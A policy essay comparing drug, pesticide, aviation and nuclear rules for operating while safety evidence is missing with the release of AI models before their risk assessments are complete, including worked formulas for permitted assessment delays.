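The argument for early access is strongest when a disease is fatal and has no other treatment. A boy with Duchenne may lose the ability to walk before a long trial ends, and a drug that arrives afterwards is too late to help him. His family may reasonably accept a high chance that the drug does nothing. Parents of boys with the disease spoke to EMA's committee several times during its review of Translarna.

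Some doctors made a similar argument for keeping Makena. When the FDA withdrew it, Christopher Zahn of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists said the decision left patients without the only approved option, according to Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023).

FDA staff replied that an ineffective drug is not really an option. In an article reported by RAPS (2020), Christina Chang and colleagues wrote that keeping such a drug on the market does not protect or promote patients' health. Makena could cause blood clots and depression, and women might have up to 20 injections during a pregnancy. Staff also argued that its continued approval would probably hold back research on better treatments. When it announced the final decision, the FDA called it tragic that nobody had yet found a treatment that worked.

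Much of this disagreement comes from applying the same argument at two different times. In 2011 Makena had succeeded in its only trial, and babies might well have died if women at risk had been denied it. By 2019 a trial almost four times as large had found no effect, so the case for access was much weaker. Early access is easier to defend if the regulator can end it quickly, so patients who want new drugs sooner have good reason to support faster withdrawals.

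### What carries over to AI models

The medical precedent supports releasing AI models early less than it first seems to. Even for a provisional drug approval, a regulator examines the data and decides whether to allow the sale, whereas SB 53 and the EU's Code leave that decision to the developer. The missing evidence also differs. Makena's second trial was mainly supposed to show whether the drug worked, whereas an AI developer usually knows that its model is useful but not yet whether it could cause severe harm. Patients also take most of the risk themselves in the hope of benefiting, unlike the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

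Medical trials are slow mainly because diseases and pregnancies take time. Most AI evaluations are much quicker, so a developer can often avoid operating a model before they are finished by waiting a few weeks. A few weeks would not have been enough for Makena's confirming trial.

A drug also stays the same during its trial. Women in 2023 received the same dose of the same hormone as women in 2011, so results from a trial that began in 2009 still applied to them. An AI developer may change a model's tools, safeguards or training within weeks, so a late result may describe a version few people still use. With each late result, the developer should identify the exact version tested and explain why it thinks the result applies to the version on sale.

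Even a completed AI assessment is weaker evidence than a good confirmatory trial. Makena's researchers could count how many babies died or fell seriously ill. AI testers can't ethically give a model to would-be attackers and measure the harm, so they always rely on substitute measures, such as scores on hacking exercises. Makena's first trial is a reason to have a second team repeat the most important tests before anyone treats the results as settled.

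Several features of the medical rules would still suit AI. The EU's public list of specific obligations would be easy to copy. If a developer released a model with one biology trial unfinished, it could use its website to list the trial, the due date and the restrictions in force until then, and put a short notice in the product.

Developers should also decide in advance what result would count as a failure. The measures for Makena's second trial were fixed beforehand, so even the company, Covis, had to agree that the trial had not verified the benefit. Covis then searched the data for groups of women who seemed to have done better. The FDA rightly treated this as weak evidence, because enough searching will usually turn up something by chance. An AI company that redefines a capability threshold after seeing the scores weakens its evidence in the same way, and there is usually no regulator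 to object.

FDORA's rule that a trial be under way before approval would need adapting for AI models. Approving Makena drove away trial volunteers. Most AI tests need no volunteers, but launching a model may well draw away the testers, who have the next model to assess. An equivalent rule would require the developer to assign staff and computing power to every remaining test before release, and to keep them assigned until the tests are finished.

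Covis and PTC Therapeutics could keep selling their drugs while they contested the evidence, so they made money from each month of dispute. The most valuable change an AI regulator could make to this arrangement would be to keep the interim safeguards in place until the dispute ended, and tighten them if the confirmatory evidence was late or unfavourable. The developer would then have a commercial reason to finish quickly, and its customers could keep using the model for everything the safeguards did not restrict.

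## Pesticides registered while data are missing

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can let a company sell a pesticide while some required safety studies are still missing. This arrangement, called conditional registration, resembles the provisional approval of a drug, but EPA has to track far more products. In 2013, government auditors found that the agency could not tell how many conditional registrations it had granted or whether companies had sent the missing studies. EPA handled the insecticide flubendiamide better because it had agreed with the makers in advance on how sales would end.

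### What the agency must find

Congress created conditional registration in 1978 to correct an unfairness, according to EPA's *Conditional Pesticide Registration*. Scientific standards had risen, so a company seeking to sell a copy of an existing pesticide needed studies the original maker had never supplied. Without them, EPA had to refuse the copy while the original stayed on sale. Section 3(c)(7) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) let EPA register such copies conditionally and added two other routes to conditional registration. The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* gives the conditions for each.

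| Product | What EPA must find | Which data may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A copy or near-copy of a pesticide already on sale | Approval would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable harm | Studies the company has not yet produced; they fall due when the makers of similar products owe theirs |
| A new use for an existing pesticide | The same | Studies of the pesticide in general, but not those about the new use |
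| A new active ingredient | Use in the meantime will cause no unreasonable harm and is in the public interest | Only studies that EPA began requiring too recently for the company to have finished them |

The rule for new active ingredients is the strictest and the closest to the situation of a new AI model. A company cannot use it to catch up on a study it neglected. Companies typically get one to four years to submit the missing data and can ask for an extension or a waiver. To keep the registration, the data must also show risks below the levels set in EPA regulations. If a company breaks a condition, EPA may cancel the registration but does not have to.

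AI rules could copy the limit on which data may be missing. Researchers keep inventing new tests, and it would be unreasonable to delay a model because it hasn't been given a test that came out the week before. But a developer has no such excuse for not having run a biology test that its own policy has required for a year.

### An agency that could not count

In 2010 an environmental group complained that EPA was overusing conditional registration and had no reliable way to follow up. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), looked into the complaint in *Pesticides* (2013). The review was supposed to include basic figures, such as how many companies had missed their deadlines, but GAO decided that EPA's data were too unreliable. It relied instead on interviews, documents and a questionnaire that 24 organisations answered.

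EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 pesticides, or 69%, as conditionally registered. The true number was lower by an unknown amount. Registrations stayed listed as conditional even after the company had submitted everything required, because the software could not change their status. Staff had also used "conditional" for unrelated matters, such as telling a company to strengthen the warnings on a label.

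The database could not flag late studies either. EPA's 20 product managers, each responsible for about 800 pesticides, tracked studies using spreadsheets, reminders, handwritten notes and memory. Otherwise the agency relied on noticing gaps during other work, such as the safety review that each pesticide gets every 15 years. In 2012, one such review found that EPA had never received two plant studies for the weedkiller foramsulfuron that were due in December 2004. Another found that EPA had received a honeybee study for the insecticide acetamiprid in 2001 and had still not reviewed it. The company was at fault in the first case and the regulator in the second, so a useful register has to record both when a study arrives and when someone has assessed it.

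EPA officials thought such cases were rare. They had checked 544 conditional registrations from 2004 to 2010 and concluded that companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time. GAO could not verify the figure, partly because EPA could not find some of the supporting documents. The figure may be roughly right, but EPA cannot expect others to rely on it without those documents.

GAO had found the same weakness in 1986, and EPA had replied that it was developing an automated system. After the 2013 review, the agency moved faster on the simpler fixes. It trained its staff, standardised data entry and introduced new codes, according to EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014). It also manually reviewed the files of all of the roughly 16,000 pesticides. But GAO did not accept that EPA had a working automated system until June 2024, 38 years after the first warning.

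By then EPA had stopped using conditional registration for new active ingredients, although it still considered the practice important for new uses and new products. There appears to have been no full audit since. GAO based its 2024 conclusion on documents that EPA supplied, so it shows that the system exists but not how many studies are late.

### The public register

In April 2014 EPA began publishing a table of the data companies had to submit, as it announced in *Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page Now Available* (2014). The 2022 edition, *Status of Conditional Registrations under FIFRA sec.3(c)(7)(C) from 2000 through 2022* (2022), shows how little such a table needs to contain. EPA registered ammonium carbamate in February 2014 and required the company to submit one study of toxicity to green algae by 24 November. EPA received the study on 24 October and marked the requirement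 "Satisfied". A later edition, *Status of Conditional Registrations under FIFRA sec.3(c)(7)(C) from 2000 through 2023*, describes few requirements as still incomplete.

A public list of unfinished AI tests could use the same columns, so that a journalist or a rival company could spot overdue items. EPA's list covers only new active ingredients, although most conditional registrations are for similar products and new uses. Such a list also cannot show whether the agency was right to accept a study, which was the problem with clothianidin.

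### Clothianidin: a study accepted, then rejected

Clothianidin is an insecticide that farmers use on seeds, and it spreads through the growing plant into its pollen and nectar. EPA registered it conditionally in 2003, partly as an alternative to older, more toxic products. One condition was that the maker, Bayer CropScience, study how prolonged exposure affected honeybees.

Bayer already had a field study, which found no apparent harm to bees. EPA (2003) rated it "Supplemental", meaning useful but not enough to meet the requirement, because Bayer had not agreed on the design with the agency beforehand. Bayer sent EPA a draft design for a new study in September 2003, and EPA's review of the draft is dated March 2004, according to the agency's *Index of Cleared Science Reviews for Clothianidin (Pc Code 044309)*. EPA assessed the finished study in 2007 and found it acceptable.

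In November 2010 EPA scientists downgraded Bayer's field study of the insecticide clothianidin to Supplemental, and EPA stated in a memo that another field study was needed. Bayer had compared hives at four sites, each with a one-hectare treated field and a matching untreated one. The two fields could be as little as 250 metres apart, and honeybees often fly much farther than that for food. EPA (2010) noted that 2 of 23 back-up nectar samples from the untreated side contained clothianidin, which suggested that the supposedly unexposed bees had visited the treated crop. If both groups of bees are exposed, a study can find no difference between them even when the insecticide is harmful.

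Clothianidin stayed on sale. Beekeepers and environmental groups asked EPA to take it off the market, but the agency refused, as Harsch reported in the farm news service Agri-Pulse. *Tom Theobald Comments On EPA Response* reproduces the agency's reply with a beekeeper's objections. EPA wrote that it would first have to find an "imminent hazard" based on reliable science, and that the critics had offered no evidence of one. Bayer had been responsible for providing evidence about bees in 2003, but seven years later, with that evidence still inadequate, the critics had to provide evidence of harm.

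EPA asked for more bee studies in its regular review of clothianidin and related insecticides. It had hoped to have the clothianidin data by 2016, but it reported that companies would still be submitting data in 2017, 14 years after the registration (EPA, 2017). Poncho 600, the seed treatment named in Bayer's 2003 draft, was still on the market in 2025.

None of this proves that clothianidin destroys bee colonies when farmers use it correctly. Bayer blamed the 2008 bee deaths on several factors, including incorrect application, and EPA maintained that the approved uses met the legal standard despite the flawed study. But the condition had no consequence if EPA accepted a study and later rejected it. The requirement should have reopened automatically in November 2010, with a new deadline and limits on use until Bayer met the requirement.

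### Flubendiamide: an exit agreed in advance

EPA registered flubendiamide, another insecticide, in 2008. The makers, Bayer and Nichino America, agreed beforehand to request its cancellation if the agency found that it was causing unreasonable harm. In January 2016, after more than seven years of sales, EPA concluded that flubendiamide endangered small aquatic invertebrates and invoked the agreement.

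The makers refused. The National Agricultural Law Center reports that Bayer accused EPA of violating due process by trying to bypass legally required proceedings. Bayer also disputed the science and denied that flubendiamide caused unreasonable harm.

EPA then began to cancel the registrations because the makers had broken a condition. The dispute was much narrower than in an ordinary cancellation, where the two sides could have argued for years about the risk to invertebrates. The main question was whether the makers had done what they agreed to do, and they plainly had not. At the end of July, six months after EPA's finding, the agency's Environmental Appeals Board upheld the cancellation, and Bayer decided not to take the case further. By comparison, the FDA took two and a half years to withdraw Makena after proposing to do so.

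The makers did win on the remaining stock. According to Bayer (2016), the board overruled EPA's proposal and allowed distributors and retailers to sell their stock and farmers to use it. An exit agreement should therefore also cover copies of the product that have already left the company.

Bayer's complaint about due process deserves some sympathy. A company that needs permission to sell can't easily refuse a condition, and a regulator could use this to avoid defending its science before an independent judge. But the makers knew the terms and earned revenue under them for years. A fair version of those terms would let the company challenge the finding quickly, before a panel of outside scientists, with sales suspended in the meantime.

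EPA decided that flubendiamide did unreasonable harm but never decided this about clothianidin, so the same agreement would have left clothianidin on sale. Taking it off sale would have required a trigger that applied when the evidence was late or inadequate, whether or not anyone had found harm.

AI developers could use both triggers. A company that releases a model with one biology trial unfinished could promise to block detailed virology questions from 1 March if the trial is not complete by then, and to withdraw the model if a named outside evaluator finds that the model crosses the threshold. If the company wrote this promise into its framework under SB 53, California's Attorney General could enforce it. The restriction should also start automatically. EPA's agreement instead depended on the makers filing a request, so EPA needed a legal proceeding.

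### The defence of conditional registration

Supporters say the system brings useful products to farmers sooner. GAO counted the views of 17 consumer, industry, legal, farming and state organisations on this question, and 14 saw significant benefits. One pointed to growers of specialty crops, who have few pesticides to choose from. Delay can also harm the environment if farmers keep using an older and more toxic product.

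Four of the five industry respondents thought late studies posed little risk, because EPA must make a safety finding before granting any conditional registration. EPA argued similarly in 2014, reporting that a 2012 analysis had found no unreasonable harm from any of the conditional registrations it examined. EPA officials told GAO that they could not recall any cancellation prompted by late data.

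That record could mean that EPA's early judgements were good, or that the agency rarely found a reason to act because it did not know which data companies still had to submit. The weedkiller Imprelis shows that the first finding is not always enough. EPA registered it conditionally in August 2010, confident that two outstanding studies would confirm what it knew. The following summer, several states reported injured spruces and pines, and within a year of the registration EPA ordered the maker, DuPont, to stop selling it.

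Critics wanted tighter limits on conditional registration. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said in *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess* that EPA had let pesticides onto the market improperly. Six of GAO's respondents wanted to end conditional registration for new active ingredients. EPA has since stopped using it for these ingredients, which suggests that the agency can manage without it where the least is known about a product.

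### Where the comparison with AI fails

Under pesticide law, EPA mostly considers the effects of a product when people follow the label or common practice. The worst risks from AI models come from people who deliberately ignore the rules, so showing that normal use is safe would miss most of what an AI assessment is for. EPA also weighs a pesticide's economic and social benefits against its harm. This comparison is reasonable for a chemical that damages some streams, but it is much harder to make for a small chance of a very large number of deaths.

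The route for near-copies also works poorly for AI models. If two pesticides have the same ingredients, a study of one is good evidence about the other. But two AI models may have nearly the same design and score about the same on most tests, yet one may be much better at a dangerous task because of a change in its training.

A model that a company hosts itself is easier to withdraw than a pesticide, because dealers have no remaining stock to sell. But people can keep copying openly released weights, so an agreement to withdraw them would have little effect.

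## Reactors and aircraft: time limits for running with a safety item missing

The makers of flubendiamide had agreed to give up their registrations on request, but when they refused, EPA needed a legal proceeding to stop sales. American airlines and nuclear plant operators have less opportunity to resist. They may operate for a limited time with certain safety equipment out of service. If they have not fixed it by the deadline, they must ground the aircraft or shut down the reactor, and the regulator does not have to prove that anyone is in danger.

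Nuclear plants can also calculate some of these limits from the risk. An AI developer could not do that calculation today, but it could copy most of the other rules.

### What may be broken on an aircraft

Before an aircraft takes off, it normally has to match its approved design, and everything that affects safety has to work. Applied strictly, this rule would ground an airliner for a broken landing light even if it flew only by day. The exception is the minimum equipment list (MEL), which names the items that may be out of service, for how long and under what conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration's guide *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how airlines write and use these lists.

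For each type of aircraft, a board of FAA specialists develops a master list from the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline then writes its own list, which must be at least as strict as the master list and needs FAA approval. Any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the airline's list must work. The lists leave out wings, engines and other obviously essential parts, so an airline can never postpone repairing those.

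The time limit depends on the item's repair category.

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Can the airline extend it without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | No |
| B | 3 days | Once, by up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | Once, by up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | No |

The repair period starts the day after someone records the fault. If a mechanic records a category B fault on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it. An airline that extends a limit should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can take away the privilege if the airline abuses it. Any other extension needs the FAA's agreement.

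Until the repair, the airline has to follow substitute procedures. Mechanics may need to lock a valve shut before the flight, or the crew may need to stay below 24,000 feet because the distance-measuring equipment has failed. The FAA does not accept vague conditions, such as allowing an item to be broken "provided procedures do not require its use". If an AI developer promises additional safeguards in a system card without describing them, the promise has the same weakness.

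An airline that wants to add a new kind of item to the list of equipment an aircraft may fly without has to explain, among other things, how losing it would affect the crew's workload and what the next most critical failure would be. Airlines also have to track how many faults each aircraft has, because one fault can make another more serious. Missing AI tests can compound in the same way. A developer that has not finished testing a model's hacking abilities should be more worried if it has not tested its misuse monitoring either.

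An aircraft that no longer meets the conditions on the list is not airworthy, and the pilot and the airline share responsibility for keeping it on the ground. A grounded aircraft earns nothing, so the airline has a strong reason to find the part. The FAA also expects the airline to have a plan for getting the parts and staff it needs to make repairs on time.

### Repairing a reactor or shutting it down

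A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set the minimum equipment for safe operation. If a safety system falls below that minimum, the plant usually has a fixed period, called a completion time, to restore it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, gives a typical example in its template *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*. When one subsystem fails, the plant has 7 days to repair it. If it misses that deadline, the operators must stop the reactor within 6 hours and have it in cold shutdown within 36.

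Engineers originally set these times by judgement, according to a task group that the NRC quotes on its website. The task group thought risk calculations could support this judgement but should not replace it. NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, later developed a method for calculating a flexible limit as an alternative to the fixed one.

The calculation divides the risk that the plant may add by the speed at which the fault adds it:

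allowed time = permitted added risk ÷ added risk per unit of time

A hypothetical reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage (serious damage to its fuel) in a normal year. While one pump is out of service, the yearly chance rises to 5 in 100,000, so the fault adds 4 in 100,000 a year. If the outage may add a total risk of at most 1 in a million, the allowed time is 0.000001 ÷ 0.00004 = 0.025 years, or about 9 days. A less important pump, whose loss raised the yearly chance only to 2 in 100,000, could stay out of service for about 36 days.

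A large, early release of radioactivity has a separate allowance, which is ten times smaller because the consequences are worse. The plant must stay within both allowances, so the shorter of the two time limits applies.

### The permitted risk and the 30-day maximum

In the 2011 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.177, NRC treats an added core-damage risk below 1 in a million as small enough to justify a permanent change to a completion time. This figure applies each time the plant uses the new limit. For a one-time extension, NRC accepts up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant takes effective extra precautions. NRC calls these figures approximate and expects its staff to also consider other evidence. It announced a new edition in *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021).

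Some plants have NRC's permission to calculate the time limit themselves when something breaks, using an industry guideline called NEI 06-09. As plants generally apply it, they must take extra precautions when the added risk reaches 1 in a million, and the time limit expires when it reaches 1 in 100,000. NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), an inspection procedure that took effect in September, mentions 1 in a million for both thresholds, though this may be loose wording.

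With an allowance of 1 in 100,000, the hypothetical reactor could run without its pump for about 91 days instead of 9, except that the calculated limit can never exceed 30 days.

The maximum protects the public if the calculation is wrong. An engineer who underestimates the added risk by a factor of ten will calculate a limit ten times too long, and the formula will not reveal the mistake. The maximum also prevents a plant from treating a minor fault as normal, since a component whose failure adds almost no calculated risk could otherwise stay broken for years.

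The NRC also generally bars a plant from using a calculated limit if every subsystem that does the same job has failed. If something else breaks during the repair, the plant has to redo the calculation within 12 hours, or within the fixed completion time if that is shorter. If the new limit has already passed, the operators must begin shutting down.

The calculation can also only lengthen the fixed limit. In the example with the 7-day completion time, a plant that calculated a limit of 2 days would still have 7, although other rules require it to assess and manage the extra risk. If AI rules let a developer use evidence of low risk to argue for a longer deadline, they should also shorten the deadline when evidence points to high risk.

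Even with a good time limit for each fault, a plant can run with one fault after another, because technical specifications usually don't restrict how often it may use a completion time. NRC inspectors therefore check that plants using calculated limits add up the risk from all their extensions over 52 weeks. A developer that releases models frequently could accumulate risk in the same way.

All of this depends on a risk model that matches the plant. NRC found that once it had approved a plant's programme, it had no routine inspection to check that the model still reflected changes to the plant. A working group visited eight plants, and NRC has since written guidance for its inspectors. Keeping a risk model of an AI system up to date would be harder, because developers change their systems much more often than utilities rebuild reactors.

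Agreeing on the method also took a long time, even though reactors had decades of operating data. The NRC accepted the industry's guideline in 2007. In 2016 it found problems while reviewing plants' applications and suspended its approval of the standard template for adopting the guideline. The industry submitted a revised template in 2018.

### Oyster Creek's 22 years on a provisional licence

The regulator's own work had no such time limit. Between 1959 and 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission, NRC's predecessor, gave 15 power reactors provisional operating licences for up to 18 months each. According to NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the full-term operating license for Oyster Creek* (1991), the operator and the regulator were to use this time to compare the plant's performance with predictions and resolve general concerns left over from licensing. Oyster Creek, a reactor in New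 Jersey, received its provisional licence on 9 April 1969 and its full-term licence on 2 July 1991.

A rule that still seems reasonable in isolation kept the provisional licence from lapsing. If a company applies for renewal at least 30 days before its licence expires, the licence stays valid until the regulator decides. Oyster Creek's owner applied for a full-term licence in March 1972, and the NRC treated the application as timely. From then on, neither the company nor the regulator had a deadline. The EU's rule for conditional medicines similarly kept Translarna on sale during the dispute over its renewal.

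In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission made matters worse by removing provisional licences from its rules, although it issued the last one in 1971. The new rules did not explain how to convert the existing licences.

The review of Oyster Creek began normally. The regulator published a notice of the application in November 1972 and finished the environmental statement in December 1974. In 1975, however, the NRC's staff stopped work on all the conversions. They had a large backlog of unresolved safety issues that affected these plants, and they wanted to decide how much a conversion review should cover.

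Two years later, the staff recommended handling the conversions through the Systematic Evaluation Program, a broader comparison of older reactors with current safety standards, to avoid duplicating work. This tied Oyster Creek's licence to the larger study's schedule. NRC published the main results for the plant in January 1983 and a supplement in July 1988. NRC's *Issuance of Full-Term Operating License DPR-16* (1991) attributes the delay to this program and to a review by the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety.

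In the meantime, NRC had Oak Ridge National Laboratory examine Oyster Creek's operating history up to 1981. In May 1982, NRC called in the plant's managers over violations involving valves and other safety equipment that had not been working. During a long shutdown from February 1983 to October 1984, the owner carried out about 11,500 maintenance tasks and modifications. The 1991 safety evaluation also had to cover important regulations issued since 1969, including requirements introduced after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

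This supervision makes the story less alarming, and NRC eventually concluded that Oyster Creek could continue to operate without endangering the public. But the plant had been running for 22 years by then, so an unfavourable finding would have come too late to protect anyone during those years. The company had also increased the reactor's output under the provisional licence. NRC's predecessor approved two increases, in 1970 and 1971, which together raised the permitted thermal power from 1,600 to 1,930 megawatts, or about 21%.

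Oyster Creek, which the NRC says shut down permanently in September 2018, spent about 45% of its working life on a type of licence intended to last no more than 18 months. When the NRC published its safety evaluation in January 1991, four reactors still had this type of licence.

AI assessments could drift in the same way if a developer had to run every newly invented test before calling an assessment complete. The list of missing tests should therefore be fixed on the day of release, and later tests should have their own deadlines. The NRC eventually took a similar approach at Oyster Creek, where it decided that several open issues did not need to delay the licence and dealt with them separately.

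While important tests are missing, a developer should also not give the model new tools or open it to many more users without first assessing those changes. They are the equivalent of Oyster Creek's power increases.

### Why the calculation fails for AI

The formula needs two risk estimates, one with everything working and one with the safety item missing. The NRC is fairly confident about the difference between them for reactors. A longer repair time exposes the plant to the same kinds of accident for longer, and operating data show how often the parts involved fail. Errors also tend to affect both estimates in the same direction, so they partly cancel out.

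Nobody has an agreed estimate of either risk for a frontier model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allowed a model with a missing biology test to add a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe in total. If an optimistic expert thinks releasing the model adds a risk of 1 in a million a year, the developer would have ten years to finish the test. If a pessimistic expert thinks it adds 1 in 1,000 a year, the developer would have less than four days. A disagreement this large would be unsurprising, and the developer would have a reason to hire the optimistic expert, whose estimate allows more time.

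Better data might eventually narrow the range, but the comparison has a deeper problem. A broken pump makes a reactor more dangerous until it is repaired, whereas skipping a test doesn't change the model. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, people have been in danger since its release, and running the test only reveals the problem. The missing test never endangered anyone if the model lacks that ability. A developer that finishes its tests by the deadline may therefore still have to restrict the model.

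One could try to estimate the added risk by multiplying the chance that the model has the dangerous ability by the harm it would then probably cause each year. But the best evidence about that chance would come from the test that the developer has not run.

The formula also assumes that risk builds up at a constant rate, so halving the time halves the risk. That is reasonable for a pump that is out of service, but much less so for an AI model. Someone might steal the model's weights on the second day and keep them forever, or its filters might hold for a month until somebody publishes a way around them.

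Reactor rules do address one kind of uncertainty, which is whether the backup for a component that failed unexpectedly has the same defect. If the plant is still investigating when the fixed completion time runs out, the NRC requires it either to include a higher chance of a shared failure in its risk calculation or to take extra precautions, such as protecting the backup. An AI developer can't do that calculation, but it can take extra precautions, as Anthropic did when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it had not ruled out a dangerous ability.

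### What works without the numbers

Setting a deadline does not require estimating the probability of an accident. Engineers set the original reactor limits by judgement, and an airline's mechanic only has to look up the missing item's category. Before releasing a model, a developer could list which tests may be late and by how many days. It might allow ten days to repeat a test that a nearly identical model had passed comfortably, but no delay for the main biological weapons tests, just as an aircraft may not fly with a wing or an engine missing. People would argue about the limits, but they would be able to see them. The developer would have no particular reason to adopt the 30-day maximum for reactors, which was set for a different technology with different risks.

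Someone outside the company should approve the list. The FAA has to approve every change to an airline's list before it takes effect, so an airline that discovers a fault can't just add the broken item. A developer that could rewrite its own list in the week of a launch would be under great pressure to move any late test into a category with a longer time limit.

Compensating measures can work even without a numerical risk estimate, but developers should not count the same safeguard twice. The NRC gives a plant credit for an extra precaution only if the plant was not already relying on it. For example, a plant might test its backup pump before taking the main one apart. If a developer has already used a model's refusal training to argue that the model is safe, that training can't also make up for a missing test. Blocking detailed questions about viruses until the test is complete would count,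 as would limiting the model to vetted customers.

The restriction also has to tighten automatically if the deadline passes. Reactor operators know in advance what they must do within 6 hours and within 36 hours, so they don't have to negotiate while the equipment is broken. A developer could specify that it will block one subject on the first day after a missed deadline and withdraw the model from new customers a week later. It should build and test those controls before release, because writing them after the deadline could take engineers a month.

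The main objection is that stopping can be dangerous. Shutting down a reactor puts demands on its cooling systems, and a hospital may depend on an AI model that its developer suddenly withdraws. The NRC allows plants to compare the risk of shutting down with the risk of continuing, but warns that a large risk on one side should not justify a longer limit until the plant has looked for ways to reduce it. For most AI models, the obvious way is to restrict the dangerous subject and leave the rest of the product running. The hospital could keep using the model to summarise patients' notes while the developer finished its virology test.

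None of this helps once a developer has released a model's weights. The minimum equipment list applies only until take-off, because after that the crew can no longer choose to stay on the ground. The airline still has to deal with the fault after the aircraft lands and before it flies again, but a developer cannot recall released weights. If an open-weight model is near a dangerous threshold, the developer should therefore finish every required test before release.

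## How long an assessment may lag as releases become more frequent

The time limits for reactors and aircraft start from a single fault, but AI developers release new models so often that a three-week limit for each one could leave people using an unassessed model for most of the year. The permitted delay therefore has to shrink as releases become more frequent, even though the actual delay tends to grow because the same testers have more models to assess.

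### Release dates and testing times in 2026

Anthropic released nine models between 5 February and 1 September 2026, counting the Fable and Mythos versions of the same model as one. OpenAI released five main models in almost the same period.

| Anthropic | Days since its last release | OpenAI | Days since its last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 5 February | – | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | – |
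| Sonnet 4.6, 17 February | 12 | GPT-5.4, 5 March | 28 |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | 49 | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 49 |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April | 9 | GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | 64 |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | 42 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 69 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | 12 | | |
| Sonnet 5, 30 June | 21 | | |
| Opus 5, 24 July | 24 | | |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | 39 | | |
| **Average gap** | **26** | **Average gap** | **52.5** |

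Anthropic's release pace has roughly doubled. Its average gap between releases in 2025 was about 55 days, based on the dates in systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*. It also released Opus 5.5 and, according to Anthropic (2026), Sonnet 5.5 later in September, making three releases that month. OpenAI's gaps lengthened until September, but it then added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, to Astra's system card only 19 days after Astra's release.

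The average time between releases depends heavily on what counts as a release. Anthropic's three Fable releases were 84 and 69 days apart, an average of 76.5 days, which is about three times the average for all its models. A developer could quote either average, so a rule based on release frequency has to define which models count.

Developers publish much less about how long their assessments take. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for and fixing weaknesses in the model's safeguards. The other figures come from individual cases and from the EU's Code of Practice.

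| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests of Astra | 3 days |
| METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 | 10 working days |
| OpenAI's decision on Astra's cyber rating, after it announced its doubt | 25 days |
| The Code's example of enough time for most kinds of evaluation | At least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days |

The first two figures show how long the outside evaluators had, not how long they needed. A full assessment also includes work on safeguards and a written case, some of which can overlap with the tests. About three or four weeks seems a reasonable estimate for a thorough assessment of a new frontier model, but a few published cases are not enough to establish an average.

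Most of these models had a system card on release day, but some parts of their assessments came later. For example, Anthropic published its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 five days after the release. The calculations below show what would happen if late assessments became routine.

### What a three-week delay means

Let L be the assessment latency in days, counted from release, and T the average number of days between releases. A developer then releases 365/T models a year, and each runs unassessed for L days. If every model stays in use, the average number running unassessed at any time is:

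average number unassessed = L ÷ T

If the releases are evenly spaced, the newest model is also unassessed for a share L/T of the time, up to a maximum of 100%. The EU's interim report allows a delay of up to 15 business days, or about 21 calendar days, although the Code requires the testing itself to be finished before release. Suppose a developer took the same 21 days to complete the assessment:

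| Days between releases | Share of time the newest model is unassessed | Average number of unassessed models |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 30 | 70% | 0.7 |
| 21 | 100% | 1 |
| 14 | 100% | 1.5 |

If the developer released a new model every 21 days or less, it could finish every assessment on time and its newest model would still never have a finished assessment. Each result would arrive just as customers were moving to the next model.

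Real releases come at uneven intervals, which changes the figures somewhat. If Anthropic had taken 21 days to assess each model in the table above, its newest model would have been unassessed on 138 of the 208 days between 5 February and 1 September, or 66% of the time. On 30 of those days, two models would have been unassessed. With the same assessment time, OpenAI's newest model would have been unassessed 40% of the time, because its releases were further apart.

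### A yearly risk budget

The reactor formula limits the risk from each outage, but a yearly limit makes more sense for AI because releases are so frequent. Let h be the risk a model adds for each day it runs before its assessment is complete, compared with running it under the safeguards the finished assessment requires. Let B be the total added risk the developer may impose in a year.

Each release adds a risk of about h × L, and there are 365/T releases a year. The total must not exceed B:

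365 × h × L ÷ T ≤ B

Rearranging this gives the longest permitted delay:

L ≤ B × T ÷ (365 × h)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 1 in 100,000 and h is 1 in 10 million. A developer that releases a model every 84 days then has at most 23 days to complete each assessment. If it releases one every 42 days, it has at most 11.5 days. If the newer models are also twice as dangerous while unassessed, the limit falls to less than 6 days, a quarter of the original limit.

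A developer might object that more frequent releases are smaller advances. If it divides the same year's progress among twice as many models, each might add only half as much risk while unassessed. Halving both T and h leaves L unchanged, so the developer could keep its 23-day lag.

This is a good argument when each release is a smaller step, but releases can come closer together without the steps getting smaller. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1, a shorter gap than the one before. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on a test of remote freelance work, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. On a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. These are large gains for ten weeks, and the second is in a field where mistakes could do serious harm.

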